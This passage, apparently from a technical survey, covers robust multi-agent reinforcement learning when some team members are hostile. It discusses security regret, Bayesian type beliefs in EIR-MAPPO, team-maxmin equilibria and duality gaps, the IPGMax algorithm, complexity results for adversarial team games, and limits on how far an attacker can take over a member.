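The difficulty disappears if the attack in each training episode is close to the worst reply to the current policy. If it is within ε of the worst, the response gap grows by at most ε per episode. In a simulator, designers can try to arrange this by training an adversary against each new policy. They cannot control how an attacker behaves in a deployed system, and that attacker may gain by behaving well for a while. Varied attacks do not solve the problem either, because an attacker can change tactics in every episode without ever using a harmful one.

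### What a central learner can achieve

Sun and Wang also give a learning method whose expected security regret is at most

$$114\,H^2S\sqrt{A\,K\,\Lambda}\;+\;\mathbb{E}[\text{response gap}],$$

where S is the number of states, A is the number of joint actions and Λ is a logarithmic factor. The first term bounds the expected return regret for any behaviour by the coalition. It grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero.

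The method never tries to identify the culprits or reconstruct what they did. In each episode, it goes through these steps:

1. Predict the rewards and states that each possible policy would produce.
2. Keep every candidate model of the environment that is still compatible with the predictions and data so far.
3. Choose a probability distribution over policies that limits the shortfall against the best value any of these candidates allows.
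4. Draw a policy from this distribution, run it for the episode and update the predictor.

Each candidate model is a set of possible outcomes rather than a single environment, so the method allows for an attacker whose behaviour keeps changing. The main technical advance is a predictor that makes one check per step, whereas an earlier general method by Appel and Kosoy checks its predictions separately for each preceding state. This improves the bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states, or a factor of ten when there are 100 states.

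The bound on return regret ensures that if a team keeps learning, its average return over many episodes approaches at least v*, even if the coalition behaves well at first and attacks later. A team that freezes its policy after training loses this protection. Its future returns then depend on the policy's security value, which the team may not be able to infer from its training data.

The method is far from practical. Step 3 assumes a procedure that solves a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly, and Sun and Wang do not show that this is possible in polynomial time. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten members with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, so $\sqrt A$ is 3,125.

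Even in a small problem with ten steps, ten states and two members who have two actions each, the first term exceeds the trivial limit of HK until about 84 billion episodes. The constants in such proofs are often loose, so this figure doesn't predict how long learning would take. The result establishes the rate at which a central learner can improve and shows that the remaining uncertainty lies in the response gap.

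### Separate members with private beliefs

Without a central controller, each member has to judge its teammates from its own observations. In the Bayesian game of Li and colleagues, each member has a hidden type, honest or hostile, that can change between episodes, so the team must work out who is hostile while doing the task.

The hostile member knows the types but can't see its teammates' current actions, because they all act at the same time. This makes it a blind attacker, so the honest members may need to randomise. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in random policies exists when the states, observations and actions are finite and policies are stationary, but an equilibrium in deterministic policies may not exist.

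A member's belief is the probability it assigns to each combination of types, given everything it has observed. Training used a prior of 0.5 that no member was hostile, with the other 0.5 divided equally among the members. In a team of two, an honest member should therefore start with a probability of one third that its partner is hostile.

Suppose an honest partner makes the expected move 90% of the time and a hostile one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one unexpected move raises the belief that the partner is hostile from 33% to

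$$\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.7}{\tfrac13\times 0.7+\tfrac23\times 0.1}=78\%.$$

A second unexpected move raises it to 96%. If the first move had been the expected one, the belief would have fallen to 14%.

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In an ex ante equilibrium, members maximise their average return under the prior probabilities of each possible set of types. In an ex interim equilibrium, they use their updated beliefs instead. In both cases, they average over the worst-case attack for each set of types.

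Suppose cooperating earns 10 with an honest partner and −10 with a hostile one, while working alone always earns 2. With a prior probability of one third that the partner is hostile, cooperating earns 3.3 on average, so a member that relies only on the prior cooperates however its partner behaves. A member that raises this probability to 78% after one unexpected move expects −5.6 from cooperating and switches to working alone.

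Li and colleagues class several earlier robust methods for teams as ex ante, and consider some of them too cautious because they prepare each member for the case where all its colleagues are hostile. They prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case attacker, whatever the true types are. This holds because beliefs converge to the truth when there are finitely many types and each has a nonzero prior probability.

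This result has little bearing on the early part of an episode, when members are still unsure who is hostile. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the StarCraft experiments below, the first 50 steps carry 92% of the total weight. Beliefs also converge to the truth only if honest and hostile members behave differently. If a hostile member imitates an honest one perfectly, its colleagues have no evidence that it is hostile, as with the courier who delivers every parcel.

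### A Bellman equation with beliefs

To calculate the value of a joint action, Li and colleagues extend the usual recursion so that it includes beliefs. Let $\bar a$ be the joint action that the members actually carry out and $b^i$ member i's belief. Their robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation, named partly after the economist John Harsanyi, who pioneered games with hidden types, is

$$Q^i_*(s,\bar a,b^i)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\hat\pi}\;r(s,\bar a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\bar a)\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid H'^i)\sum_{\bar a'}\bar\pi(\bar a'\mid H',b',\theta)\,Q^i_*(s',\bar a',b'^i).$$

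Here π is the honest members' joint policy, $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy, and θ is the list of types. $H'^i$ is what member i has observed by the next step, and $\bar\pi$ takes hostile members' actions from $\hat\pi$ and the other members' actions from π. The value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the possible next states, types, and next joint actions, with types weighted by the member's updated belief.

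If the sets of states, actions and beliefs are finite and every member follows Bayes' rule exactly, the update is a contraction, like Shapley's operator, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Beliefs are probabilities and can take infinitely many values, so applying the theorem as stated requires rounding them to a finite set. The equation also maximises over the honest members' joint policy, which is hard to find when those members choose independently.

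### How EIR-MAPPO trains the members

The learning algorithm, EIR-MAPPO (for "ex interim robust"), builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. EIR-MAPPO trains policies for the honest members, policies for the attacker, a critic and a belief network.

Each training episode starts by randomly assigning the members' types, honest or hostile. If a member was honest, its cooperative policy shifts towards actions with high estimated value. If it was hostile, the attacker's policy shifts towards actions with low estimated value, and the cooperative policy is not updated from that member's moves because it did not choose them.

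Bayes' rule requires knowing how honest and hostile colleagues would behave, and members don't have this information in deployment. Li and colleagues therefore train the belief network to predict the types from a member's own observations, using the true types as labels. The network has an internal memory that summarises earlier steps. Members still use the network in deployment, but neither it nor their policies are trained further.

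As in the two-timescale methods for single protagonists, the attacker learns faster than the defenders. Li and colleagues prove that training then converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1 under these assumptions:

- The defenders' learning rate becomes negligible compared with the attacker's. Both rates shrink, but slowly enough that learning doesn't stop too early. The comparison takes into account how often each member is hostile.
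- The value function changes smoothly, and the policies' parameters stay bounded.
- Training visits every combination of state, action and type infinitely often.
- Errors from noise, the critic and the belief network average out instead of pushing the updates in a consistent direction.
- For every set of types, there is an equilibrium that training approaches from any starting point.

The last assumption is very strong because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. It fails in the earlier coordination game with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, where training can settle on different equilibria from different starting points. It's also doubtful in matching pennies, where a fast adversary keeps switching between heads and tails. Li and colleagues acknowledge that convergence from any starting point within a known amount of data, without such restrictive assumptions, remains an open problem.

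In practice, a higher learning rate for the attacker made training unstable in some environments. Li and colleagues instead gave both sides the same constant learning rate and updated the attacker five or ten times as often as the defenders. The attacker still learns faster, but the constant ratio doesn't satisfy the theorem, which requires the defenders' speed relative to the attacker's to go to zero.

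### The EIR-MAPPO experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method in three environments. The first is a repeated matrix game in which two agents earn a reward for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. The second is Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a 12 × 12 grid and must cooperate to collect some of it. The third is a battle in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where four marines, one of them hostile, fight three enemies controlled by the game.

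The researchers compared EIR-MAPPO with five other methods. MAPPO and MADDPG are standard cooperative methods without special protection. M3DDPG trains agents to handle small worst-case changes to their teammates' actions, and RMAAC trains them to handle disturbed observations. EAR-MAPPO is an ex ante version of EIR-MAPPO without beliefs. They also trained a version of EIR-MAPPO called True Type, which receives the agents' real types and so shows how well the method would do with perfect knowledge of them.

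For the main test, they trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies and trained a new attacker against every member in turn. With N members, this gives 5 × N attacks per method.

| Environment | Attacks per method | Best possible reward under attack | EIR-MAPPO's average margin over the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 10 | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 20 | 1.0 | 5.88% |
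| StarCraft | 20 | 20 | 25.45% |

EIR-MAPPO came close to the best possible reward against the newly trained attackers in all three environments, and matched True Type. Without an attacker, it did about as well as MAPPO, so the protection did not noticeably reduce ordinary cooperation. The best possible reward in the matrix game, 50 over 100 rounds, is consistent with the matching task, where an honest member can guarantee 1/2 per round against a blind attacker.

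The percentages in the table average over many kinds of uncertainty, including newly trained attackers, members that act at random, three levels of noise in one member's observations, and attackers trained against a different method, so they don't measure worst-case performance. EIR-MAPPO did not score highest in every individual comparison. In the matrix game, methods with predictable policies sometimes scored higher because the attacker happened to make a choice that suited them.

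The StarCraft recordings suggest how beliefs help. A hostile marine moving down the map drew two marines trained with MADDPG out of the battle, leaving the last one to face three enemies. With marines trained by EAR-MAPPO, the hostile marine advanced as if to help. Two damaged marines retreated, apparently relying on it for cover, and left a weaker teammate exposed. Marines trained with EIR-MAPPO concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, and healthy marines moved forward to shield damaged ones. These are individual episodes, so they do not show how often each behaviour occurred.

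The comparison with EAR-MAPPO does not clearly isolate the effect of beliefs. In the published settings, the belief network has memory but the policy networks do not, so removing beliefs seems to remove the members' memory as well. Testing a version with memory but no explicit beliefs would show whether the benefit comes from estimating teammates' types or just from remembering what they did.

EIR-MAPPO also coped with disturbed observations, although it hadn't trained on them, while RMAAC did poorly against hostile actions. Li and colleagues explain that a member with a disturbed observation harms the team by choosing a wrong action, and EIR-MAPPO's training covers wrong actions. RMAAC's training doesn't cover hostile actions, because a hostile member can choose actions that no small observation error would produce.

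The rules of the environments limit how much harm an attacker can do. In StarCraft, the hostile marine can't shoot its teammates. In the foraging task, Li and colleagues switched off collisions so that the attacker couldn't block the way. The results therefore mostly concern attackers that withhold help or mislead their teammates. As in the single-agent experiments, newly trained attackers may fail to find the worst possible attack.

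### Attackers that are not worst-case

A member can't work out what a hostile colleague is trying to do just from a belief about who is hostile. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, point out that EIR-MAPPO prepares the team only for a worst-case attacker. A faulty robot, or an attacker with some other aim, may behave differently, and a defence designed for the worst case may lose reward unnecessarily. They add that gradient training may find an attacker that is only locally the worst, and that defenders may become too specialised against it.

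Their method, BATPAL, replaces the single hostile type with several levels of severity. It measures how much an attack harms a fixed reference team, trained without attackers. If this team normally earns 100 and the worst attack by a certain member reduces that to 20, an attack that leaves 80 has a severity of

$$\frac{100-80}{100-20}=0.25.$$

If severity is divided into four equal levels, this attack falls in the mildest. BATPAL searches for the worst attack within each level and trains the team to adapt to its beliefs about which member is hostile and how severe the attack is.

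Dividing attacks by severity limits how far a policy designed for one level can fall short of the best response to an attack in that level. The reference team earns at least 80 against every attack in the mildest level, and no policy can earn more than 100, so a policy designed for that level falls at most 20 short. With only one level, the limit on this shortfall is 80. The proof assumes that members see the full state. The limit applies to a policy designed for a known culprit and level, but the trained team has to infer both.

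Kazari and Dán report that BATPAL outperformed existing robust methods against many kinds of attack. It aims to reduce the average shortfall under a prior over attackers, so a rare but highly damaging attack counts for less than it would in a security value.

In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (2024), Nika, Nöther and colleagues allow an attacker to corrupt any set of up to k members at deployment. They define an equilibrium that accounts for this and prove that it exists even when members have different rewards. Their practical algorithm, ART, trains the members independently by gradient steps, with the attacker's steps opposing the defenders'.

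### Hostile members during training

EIR-MAPPO relies on safe training because its belief network needs the true types as labels. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) covers members that are hostile while the team is learning. There is no central trainer. Each member sees the full state and all actions but only its own reward, and exchanges value estimates with its neighbours. An earlier study by the same group showed that a single selfish member could mislead the rest into maximising that member's reward.

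The defence limits the influence of extreme messages. Each honest member converts each neighbour's report into a single number, discards a fixed count of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. If the numbers are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 90, discarding one from each end gives an average of 4.7 instead of 21.4.

Figura and colleagues prove that the honest members' policies converge to within a bounded distance of a local optimum. The proof assumes that each honest member has at most m hostile neighbours and that the hostile members' policies eventually stop changing. It also requires the network to be "(2m + 1)-robust", where robustness measures how well connected the network is.

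This defence works because several neighbours report on the same quantity, so the honest reports can outweigh a false one. It doesn't protect the team against hostile actions. Sun and Wang note that a hostile action changes the shared state as soon as the member carries it out, and that filtering messages can't undo the damage.

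## What fails when team members choose independently

Even if everyone knows which member is hostile and all members see the state, the honest members differ from a lone protagonist because each makes its random choices independently. This difference alone invalidates several of the results that make two-player zero-sum games solvable, even in a game with a single round.

### Heads or tails with a teammate

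Two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails at the same time. The team earns 1 if the teammates match and the adversary picks the other side, and 0 otherwise. For example, two robots might have to carry a crate through one of two doors while an attacker blocks one of them. If the teammates choose heads with probabilities x and y and the adversary with probability z, the team's expected reward is

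$$xy(1-z)+(1-x)(1-y)z.$$

An adversary that knows x and y picks the side that leaves the team with less, so the team's guarantee is the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). When both teammates toss fair coins, both products are 1/4. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, proves that no other probabilities do better. If x + y is at most 1, then xy is at most x(1 − x), which never exceeds 1/4. If x + y is more than 1, the same argument shows that (1 − x)(1 − y) never exceeds 1/4.

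If the teammates share one coin toss that the adversary can't see, they can use it to both choose heads or both choose tails. The adversary then guesses their side half the time, so their guarantee doubles to 1/2.

Without a shared coin, it also matters who commits first. If the team commits first, it can guarantee only 1/4. If the adversary has to commit to z first, the teammates can both choose the side it is less likely to pick, which earns them at least 1/2. The difference of 1/4 is the duality gap. Von Neumann's theorem rules out such a gap when the team can use any probability distribution over its joint actions, but two separate coins can't produce some distributions, such as both heads half the time and both tails the other half.

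The team needs the shared coin only when its actions must be unpredictable. If the team knows the adversary's strategy, its best reply can be a fixed joint action, such as both members choosing heads, which they can carry out separately. Against a single adversary, the duality gap therefore equals what the team loses by not sharing a secret coin.

Teammates can share a coin toss without communicating during play. In Farina's description, they write several joint plans in advance, put them in envelopes and pick one at random, or they agree on a signal such as a common clock and use it to seed the same random number generator. A compromised teammate makes this riskier because it may also know the seed. If the adversary knows the coin toss, a team that follows it earns 0, less than the 1/4 that separate coins guarantee. The honest members would then need a new secret, which they can exchange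 only if they know whom to exclude and have a private channel.

### Equilibria with different values

The heads-or-tails game has three Nash equilibria. In one, all three players toss fair coins and the team earns 1/4 on average. In the other two, all three choose the same side and the team earns 0. A teammate that switches sides alone causes a mismatch, which also earns 0, and the adversary has no reason to switch. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses this game, with the adversary's labels swapped, to show that the ratio between a team's payoffs in its best and worst equilibria has no upper limit.

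Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because all their equilibria have the same value and combining policies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium. Here, if the teammates follow the all-heads equilibrium and the adversary follows the all-tails one, the team earns 1 and the adversary would gain by switching.

Training is unlikely to stay at the all-heads equilibrium. If both teammates choose tails with a small probability δ, their guarantee rises from 0 to δ², and the more often one of them chooses tails, the more the other gains by doing the same. Exact gradient steps from "always heads" leave the policies unchanged, but training amplifies any small amount of noise.

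Improving one member at a time works less well. If the second teammate chooses heads 99% of the time, the first can raise the guarantee most by choosing heads 1% of the time. The guarantee is then 0.0099, and neither teammate can raise it alone. Basilico and colleagues tested an algorithm that re-optimises one member at a time, and proved that its result can be worth nothing when it starts from a deterministic plan.

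In other games, small changes don't help. Suppose two teammates choose between plans A and B, earning 10 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 0 if they differ, and the adversary has no influence. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, and the members return to it after small deviations, because each gains by moving towards A only if its partner chooses A with probability above 2/7. If each member starts with a random probability of choosing A and both follow small gradient steps, they end up at B about 16% of the time.

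### The max-min operator for a team

For a team of k members who randomise separately, the only change to Shapley's operator is that the maximum runs over k separate sets of probabilities:

$$(T_{\text{team}}V)(s)=\max_{p_1,\dots,p_k}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{a,b}p_1(a_1)\cdots p_k(a_k)\,q(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s')\Big].$$

This operator is still a contraction. The original proof doesn't require the protagonist to be able to choose every possible distribution, so it also holds when team members randomize independently. Repeated updates therefore converge as before.

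If heads or tails is repeated forever with γ = 0.9 and the team members choose independently, the team's value satisfies V = 0.25 + 0.9V, so V = 2.5. If they share a new coin flip in every round, V = 0.5 + 0.9V, so V = 5.

The best return the team can guarantee is 2.5, provided the adversary sees everything the members base their choices on. If the teammates could see each other's first coin toss and the adversary saw nothing, they could use that toss as a shared secret from then on.

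A convergent operator is less useful here than in a two-player game, because 2.5 is not the value of the game in the two-player sense. If the adversary has to commit first, the team can get at least 5, and all three players choosing heads in every round is an equilibrium in which the team gets 0.

Each update is also harder to compute. Standard software can quickly solve the two-player matrix game in each state as a linear program. But when team members choose separately, the problem contains products of their unknown probabilities and can have many local optima.

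### The best equilibrium for the team

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the concept that selects the good equilibrium. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members' separate policies achieve the highest worst-case return possible for separate policies, and the adversary plays a policy against which no member can gain by changing alone. Every finite one-round game with one adversary has such an equilibrium. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends this result to a class of games with infinitely many strategies.

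No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than the team-maxmin value. At any Nash equilibrium the adversary already plays a best reply, so the team earns exactly what its policies guarantee, and by definition no separate policies guarantee more than that value.

When both teammates toss fair coins, the strategies form an equilibrium only if the adversary does too. Heads and tails are equally good for the adversary, but if it always chose tails, either teammate could raise the team's reward from 1/4 to 1/2 by always choosing heads.

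Basilico and colleagues proved a tight bound on what a team loses when its members randomize independently instead of sharing a coin. If k teammates have m actions each and rewards lie between 0 and 1, sharing a coin multiplies the guarantee by at most $m^{k-1}$. To see why, suppose the first member keeps the probabilities that the best shared plan gives to its own actions, and each of the others chooses uniformly among the actions it takes in that plan. Every joint action in the plan then occurs with at least $1/m^{k-1}$ of its planned probability. Rewards can't be negative, so the guarantee falls by no more than that factor.

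The worst case is a game in which the team earns 1 only if all its members and the adversary choose the same option. With four teammates and three options, the team can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 using a shared coin, which is 27 times the 1/81 it can guarantee using separate coins.

Typical losses may be much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games with random rewards for each of many sizes. With two teammates and many actions, the team's value with a shared coin was only about 15% higher than with the best separate policies they found, and the ratio of the two values stayed close to 1 with four teammates. But games with random rewards seldom require exact agreement, so a team whose task requires several members to do the same unpredictable thing is closer to the worst case. In one structured class of games, modelled on firms that compete on price, sharing a coin seemed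 to matter more as the number of actions grew.

When the opponent is also a team, both sides lose by randomising separately. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the duality gap is the sum of the two losses. For two teams of k members with two actions each and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is

$$2\left(1-2^{1-k}\right).$$

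The duality gap is 1 for teams of two and approaches 2, the whole range of rewards, as the teams grow. In the paper's example, a team whose members all choose the same action beats a team whose members don't, and if both teams manage it, they play matching pennies. When a large team has to commit first and stay unpredictable, its members will rarely all choose the same action by chance, so the other team can almost always win by agreeing on a fixed action. The journal version, *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019), extends the results to teams of different sizes.

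Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard, and so is approximating its value closely, even with two teammates and rewards of only 0 and 1. In experiments by Basilico and colleagues, a general-purpose solver with a one-hour limit usually found the exact answer for two teammates with up to 15 actions each, but for three or four teammates it did so only with five actions each. Each update of the team operator requires solving such a problem in every state.

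### IPGMax

If the best equilibrium is out of reach, a team can settle for any equilibrium. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this in Markov games with one adversary. They call it Independent Policy GradientMax, or IPGMax:

1. Give every team member a starting policy, which is a probability for each action in each state.
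2. Compute the adversary's exact best reply to the team's current policies.
3. Let every member take one gradient step on its own probabilities against that reply. All members step at the same time. If a step leads to invalid probabilities, replace them with the nearest valid ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then pick the team's policies from one of those rounds at random.
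5. Solve a linear program to find an adversary policy that completes an approximate equilibrium.

Steps 2 and 3 follow the same principle as the double loop for linear-quadratic games.

In the one-round heads-or-tails game, suppose both teammates start by choosing heads with probability 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The adversary's best reply is heads, so both teammates lower their probability of heads to 0.89. Their probability of tails grows by 10% per round of learning and passes 0.5 after 17 rounds. The adversary then keeps switching sides, and the teammates' probabilities stay between 0.45 and 0.55, which guarantees at least 0.20. A smaller learning rate narrows this range.

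The last step is necessary because the best replies in step 2 are usually predictable actions, and neither "always heads" nor "always tails" completes the equilibrium. The linear program searches for a mixture of attacks against which no member gains by changing alone. Such a mixture exists whenever no small change by the team would raise its guarantee. For small changes, the effect of everyone changing at once is close to the sum of the effects of each member changing alone, so the problem is nearly linear, and linear programming duality then implies that the mixture exists. Kalogiannis and colleagues needed considerably more work to extend this argument to Markov games, where the future value of a state also depends on the team's policies.

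The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε, where ε is the most that any player can still gain by changing its policy alone. The members' action counts are added rather than multiplied, so ten members with five actions each contribute 50 instead of almost ten million. The members need no shared randomness or communication during play.

"Polynomial" does not mean fast, however. The number of rounds in the published algorithm is

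$$T=\frac{512\,S^8D^4\left(\sum_k A_k+B\right)^4}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^{12}},$$

where S is the number of states, $A_k$ and B are the numbers of actions of member k and the adversary, and D is a number of at least 1 that grows when policies can lead to states that are rare at the start. For repeated heads or tails with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gives at least 6.6 × 10²¹ rounds. The formula covers the worst case, and the 17 rounds in the example suggest how loose it can be.

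The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the algorithm finds. If the teammates start at "always heads", the gradient is zero, so the algorithm stays there and returns an equilibrium worth 0. In the game with plans A and B, it may return the equilibrium worth 4. The score of the strategies it returns is still close to their true worst case, because the adversary in an approximate equilibrium is close to a best reply.

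The guarantee also holds for some round of training, not necessarily the last, so step 4 picks a round at random. Drawing several rounds makes it more likely that at least one is good. The analysis assumes exact gradients and exact best replies. Kalogiannis and colleagues leave it to future work whether a two-timescale method could replace the separate computation for the adversary. IPGMax requires a known adversary and fully observed states, so it doesn't apply directly to a team that must work out who is hostile.

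### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Complexity theory can show whether a better algorithm than IPGMax is likely to exist. The results below concern one-round games. These are a special case of Markov games, so the hardness results also apply to Markov games.

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the question is how long it takes to find one. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a kind of fixed-point argument guarantees a solution, and it includes finding equilibria in general games. CLS is a smaller class in which a solution is also guaranteed by a local-search argument, where some quantity keeps improving until it can improve no further. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Nobody has proved that either class contains problems without fast algorithms, but *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix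 Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) cites cryptographic evidence that both do.

| Players | Complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision to which the result applies |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | Exact |
| Team against one adversary | CLS-complete | Error exponentially small in the size of the game |
| Team against team, two or more on each side | PPAD-complete | Error that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game |

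For the middle row, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) proved in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* that the problem belongs to CLS. For the local-search argument, they showed that a smoothed version of the team's worst-case return improves with every round of an algorithm much like IPGMax. CLS-hardness follows from an earlier result for large teams without an adversary.

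That left open whether small teams might be easier. Two teammates with no opponent can easily find an equilibrium by looking up the largest entry in their reward table. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding one adversary makes finding an equilibrium CLS-complete. The proof uses the adversary to force the two teammates to adopt nearly the same probabilities, and finding an equilibrium with that property was already known to be hard. The paper also gives a game with two teammates and one adversary whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so an algorithm that outputs fractions can only approximate it.

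The CLS result is compatible with IPGMax's polynomial running time because the two results treat precision differently. With IPGMax, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000, and so does every further decimal place. CLS-hardness rules out, under the usual assumptions, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of decimal places. A team that can accept an error of 0.01 doesn't need such an algorithm, so the CLS result is a weak objection to training teams against one adversary. The risk of reaching a poor equilibrium matters more.

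The result in the last row is more discouraging. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) proves that finding equilibria in games of two against two is as hard as finding them in general games, where players' interests can conflict in any way. This holds even for moderate precision, so no counterpart of IPGMax exists for two teams unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The proof builds a game whose equilibria encode either the values in a logical circuit or the solution to another hard problem. It is still unknown whether the problem is as hard when the allowed error stays fixed, for example at 0.01, as the game grows.

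### One attacker or several

A team with three compromised members can fit either of the last two rows of the table. If a single attacker controls all three, it can coordinate them and give them a shared, secret source of randomness, so they count as one adversary with a larger set of actions. If each member has five actions, for example, the attacker has 125 joint actions. If three attackers act separately, the game is between two teams.

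The extra difficulty arises because separate attackers without shared randomness can't carry out every mixture of joint attacks that a single attacker can. The linear program in IPGMax returns a mixture of joint attacks, such as "both heads half the time and both tails the other half", so the result need not be an equilibrium for separate attackers.

Separate attackers make the equilibrium harder to find, but they don't make the worst case any worse for the defenders. When the team's policy doesn't change, a single attacker can do its best by choosing one fixed joint action in each state. Separate attackers can do the same if they agree on the actions beforehand. A designer who cares about worst-case return can therefore plan for one coordinated attacker, which makes the equilibrium easier to find.

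Separately trained attackers may fail to find a plan that requires them to act together. Suppose two hostile members can stop the team from opening a door only if both push against it. Neither gains by pushing alone, so both may learn to do nothing. A test with such attackers would overestimate the team's security value.

Hollender and colleagues studied a case in which separate attackers don't add this difficulty. The reward is a sum of two-player terms, none of which involves two attackers. Finding an equilibrium is then CLS-complete, as with a single adversary, and a simple gradient method takes time proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for IPGMax.

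### What a convergence claim can mean

Asymptotic convergence means training would reach its target if it continued forever. The hardness results don't rule this out, because they concern how long training takes. But an algorithm that reached an equilibrium in every two-against-two game within a polynomial number of steps, each requiring little computation, would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. A general convergence theorem for these games must therefore allow very long training, cover only some of the games, or guarantee something weaker than an equilibrium.

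Simple gradient methods often fail even to converge eventually. In the heads-or-tails game, let u, v and w be how far the three players' probabilities of heads are above 0.5. The team's expected reward is then

$$\tfrac14+uv-w(u+v).$$

The last term is a game of matching pennies between the team and the adversary. The term uv rewards the teammates for leaning the same way, so a small shared lean reinforces itself. If all three players take gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the fair-coin equilibrium grows by about 6% per round on average. The extragradient method turned the outward spiral into an inward one in ordinary matching pennies, but here it only slows the growth to about 4.5% per round. IPGMax avoids the spiral because the adversary plays its best response before each team step.

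Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, proved that a similar failure occurs in a game between two teams of two. When teammates on both sides make the same choice as each other, the teams play matching pennies for a reward of 1. If only one team's members agree, that team wins a smaller amount. The only equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins. Plain gradient steps, the extragradient method and two other standard methods fail to converge from almost every starting point when their learning rates are fixed and small enough. In experiments on a modified version of the game, the averages of the policies converged to points that weren't equilibria.

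They also proposed a remedy in which each player keeps a slowly moving estimate of the equilibrium and uses it to correct its steps. The method converges, including in their own example, if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the game meets certain conditions.

Team algorithms also differ in what they are claimed to converge to. A Nash equilibrium may be worth nothing to the team, and no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the team-maxmin equilibrium in general. Some convergence claims rely on assumptions that rule out these difficulties. EIR-MAPPO's, for example, assumes there is an equilibrium that training approaches from every starting point.

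A designer can still easily compute the team's worst-case return in small games once the team's policies are frozen and the hostile member is known. For the heads-or-tails team, this only requires comparing xy with (1 − x)(1 − y).

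## What the adversary is rewarded for and how much it controls

Planning for one coordinated attacker doesn't settle how strong it should be in training or what it should try to achieve. RARL caps the adversary's force, and the cap can be adjusted until the robot struggles but still learns. An attacker that completely takes over a team member has no such cap, because it chooses the member's whole action. If the task needs every member, the attacker can hold the reward at zero whatever the others do, so they learn nothing.

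### Tasks with and without a spare member

Suppose two robots earn 1 when both lift a crate and 0 otherwise. The honest robot lifts with probability x and the hostile one with probability z, so the expected reward is xz. The hostile robot sets z = 0, which makes both the expected reward and its gradient with respect to x zero for every x. If each lift also reduces the team's reward by 0.1 for the energy used, then with z still at 0 the expected reward is −0.1x. The honest robot therefore learns never to lift, so it is useless to a cooperative partner too.

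In a version with three robots, the crate still needs only two. If the hostile robot refuses to lift and the honest ones lift with probabilities x and y, the expected reward is xy. The first honest robot's gradient is y, so each honest robot learns to lift more as long as the other sometimes lifts, and if both always lift, the reward is 1. The attack still slows learning. If each honest robot starts by lifting 10% of the time, its gradient is 0.18 when all three are honest and 0.10 when one is hostile.

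In general, a team of n that needs k working members to complete a task can tolerate m hostile ones only if n − m is at least k and the hostile members can't obstruct the rest. The StarCraft test that Li and colleagues used for EIR-MAPPO has a spare member in this sense, since three marines against three enemies is a standard task in the benchmark.

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, also found small teams harder to protect. In StarCraft battles where one marine malfunctioned at each step with probability 0.2, QMIX, a standard cooperative method, had an average return of 1.14 with three marines and 4.18 with eight. Their own method, MARTA, raised these to 2.45 and 4.57. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two battles also differ in other ways and each figure is an average over three seeds.

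### Ways to limit a takeover

A designer can limit how often a takeover happens, how long it lasts, how many members it affects or how far the hostile behaviour may depart from normal. The table applies these limits to ten steps of the two-robot task, leaving out the energy cost and assuming that robots always lift unless the attacker prevents it.

| Limit | Setting | Worst expected reward over ten steps |
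|---|---|---|
| None | One robot hostile throughout | 0 |
| Probability | A takeover at each step with probability 0.2 | 8 |
| Duration | At most three hostile steps | 7 |
| Price | The attacker pays 0.5 per hostile step | 0 |
| Price | The attacker pays 1.5 per hostile step | 10 |
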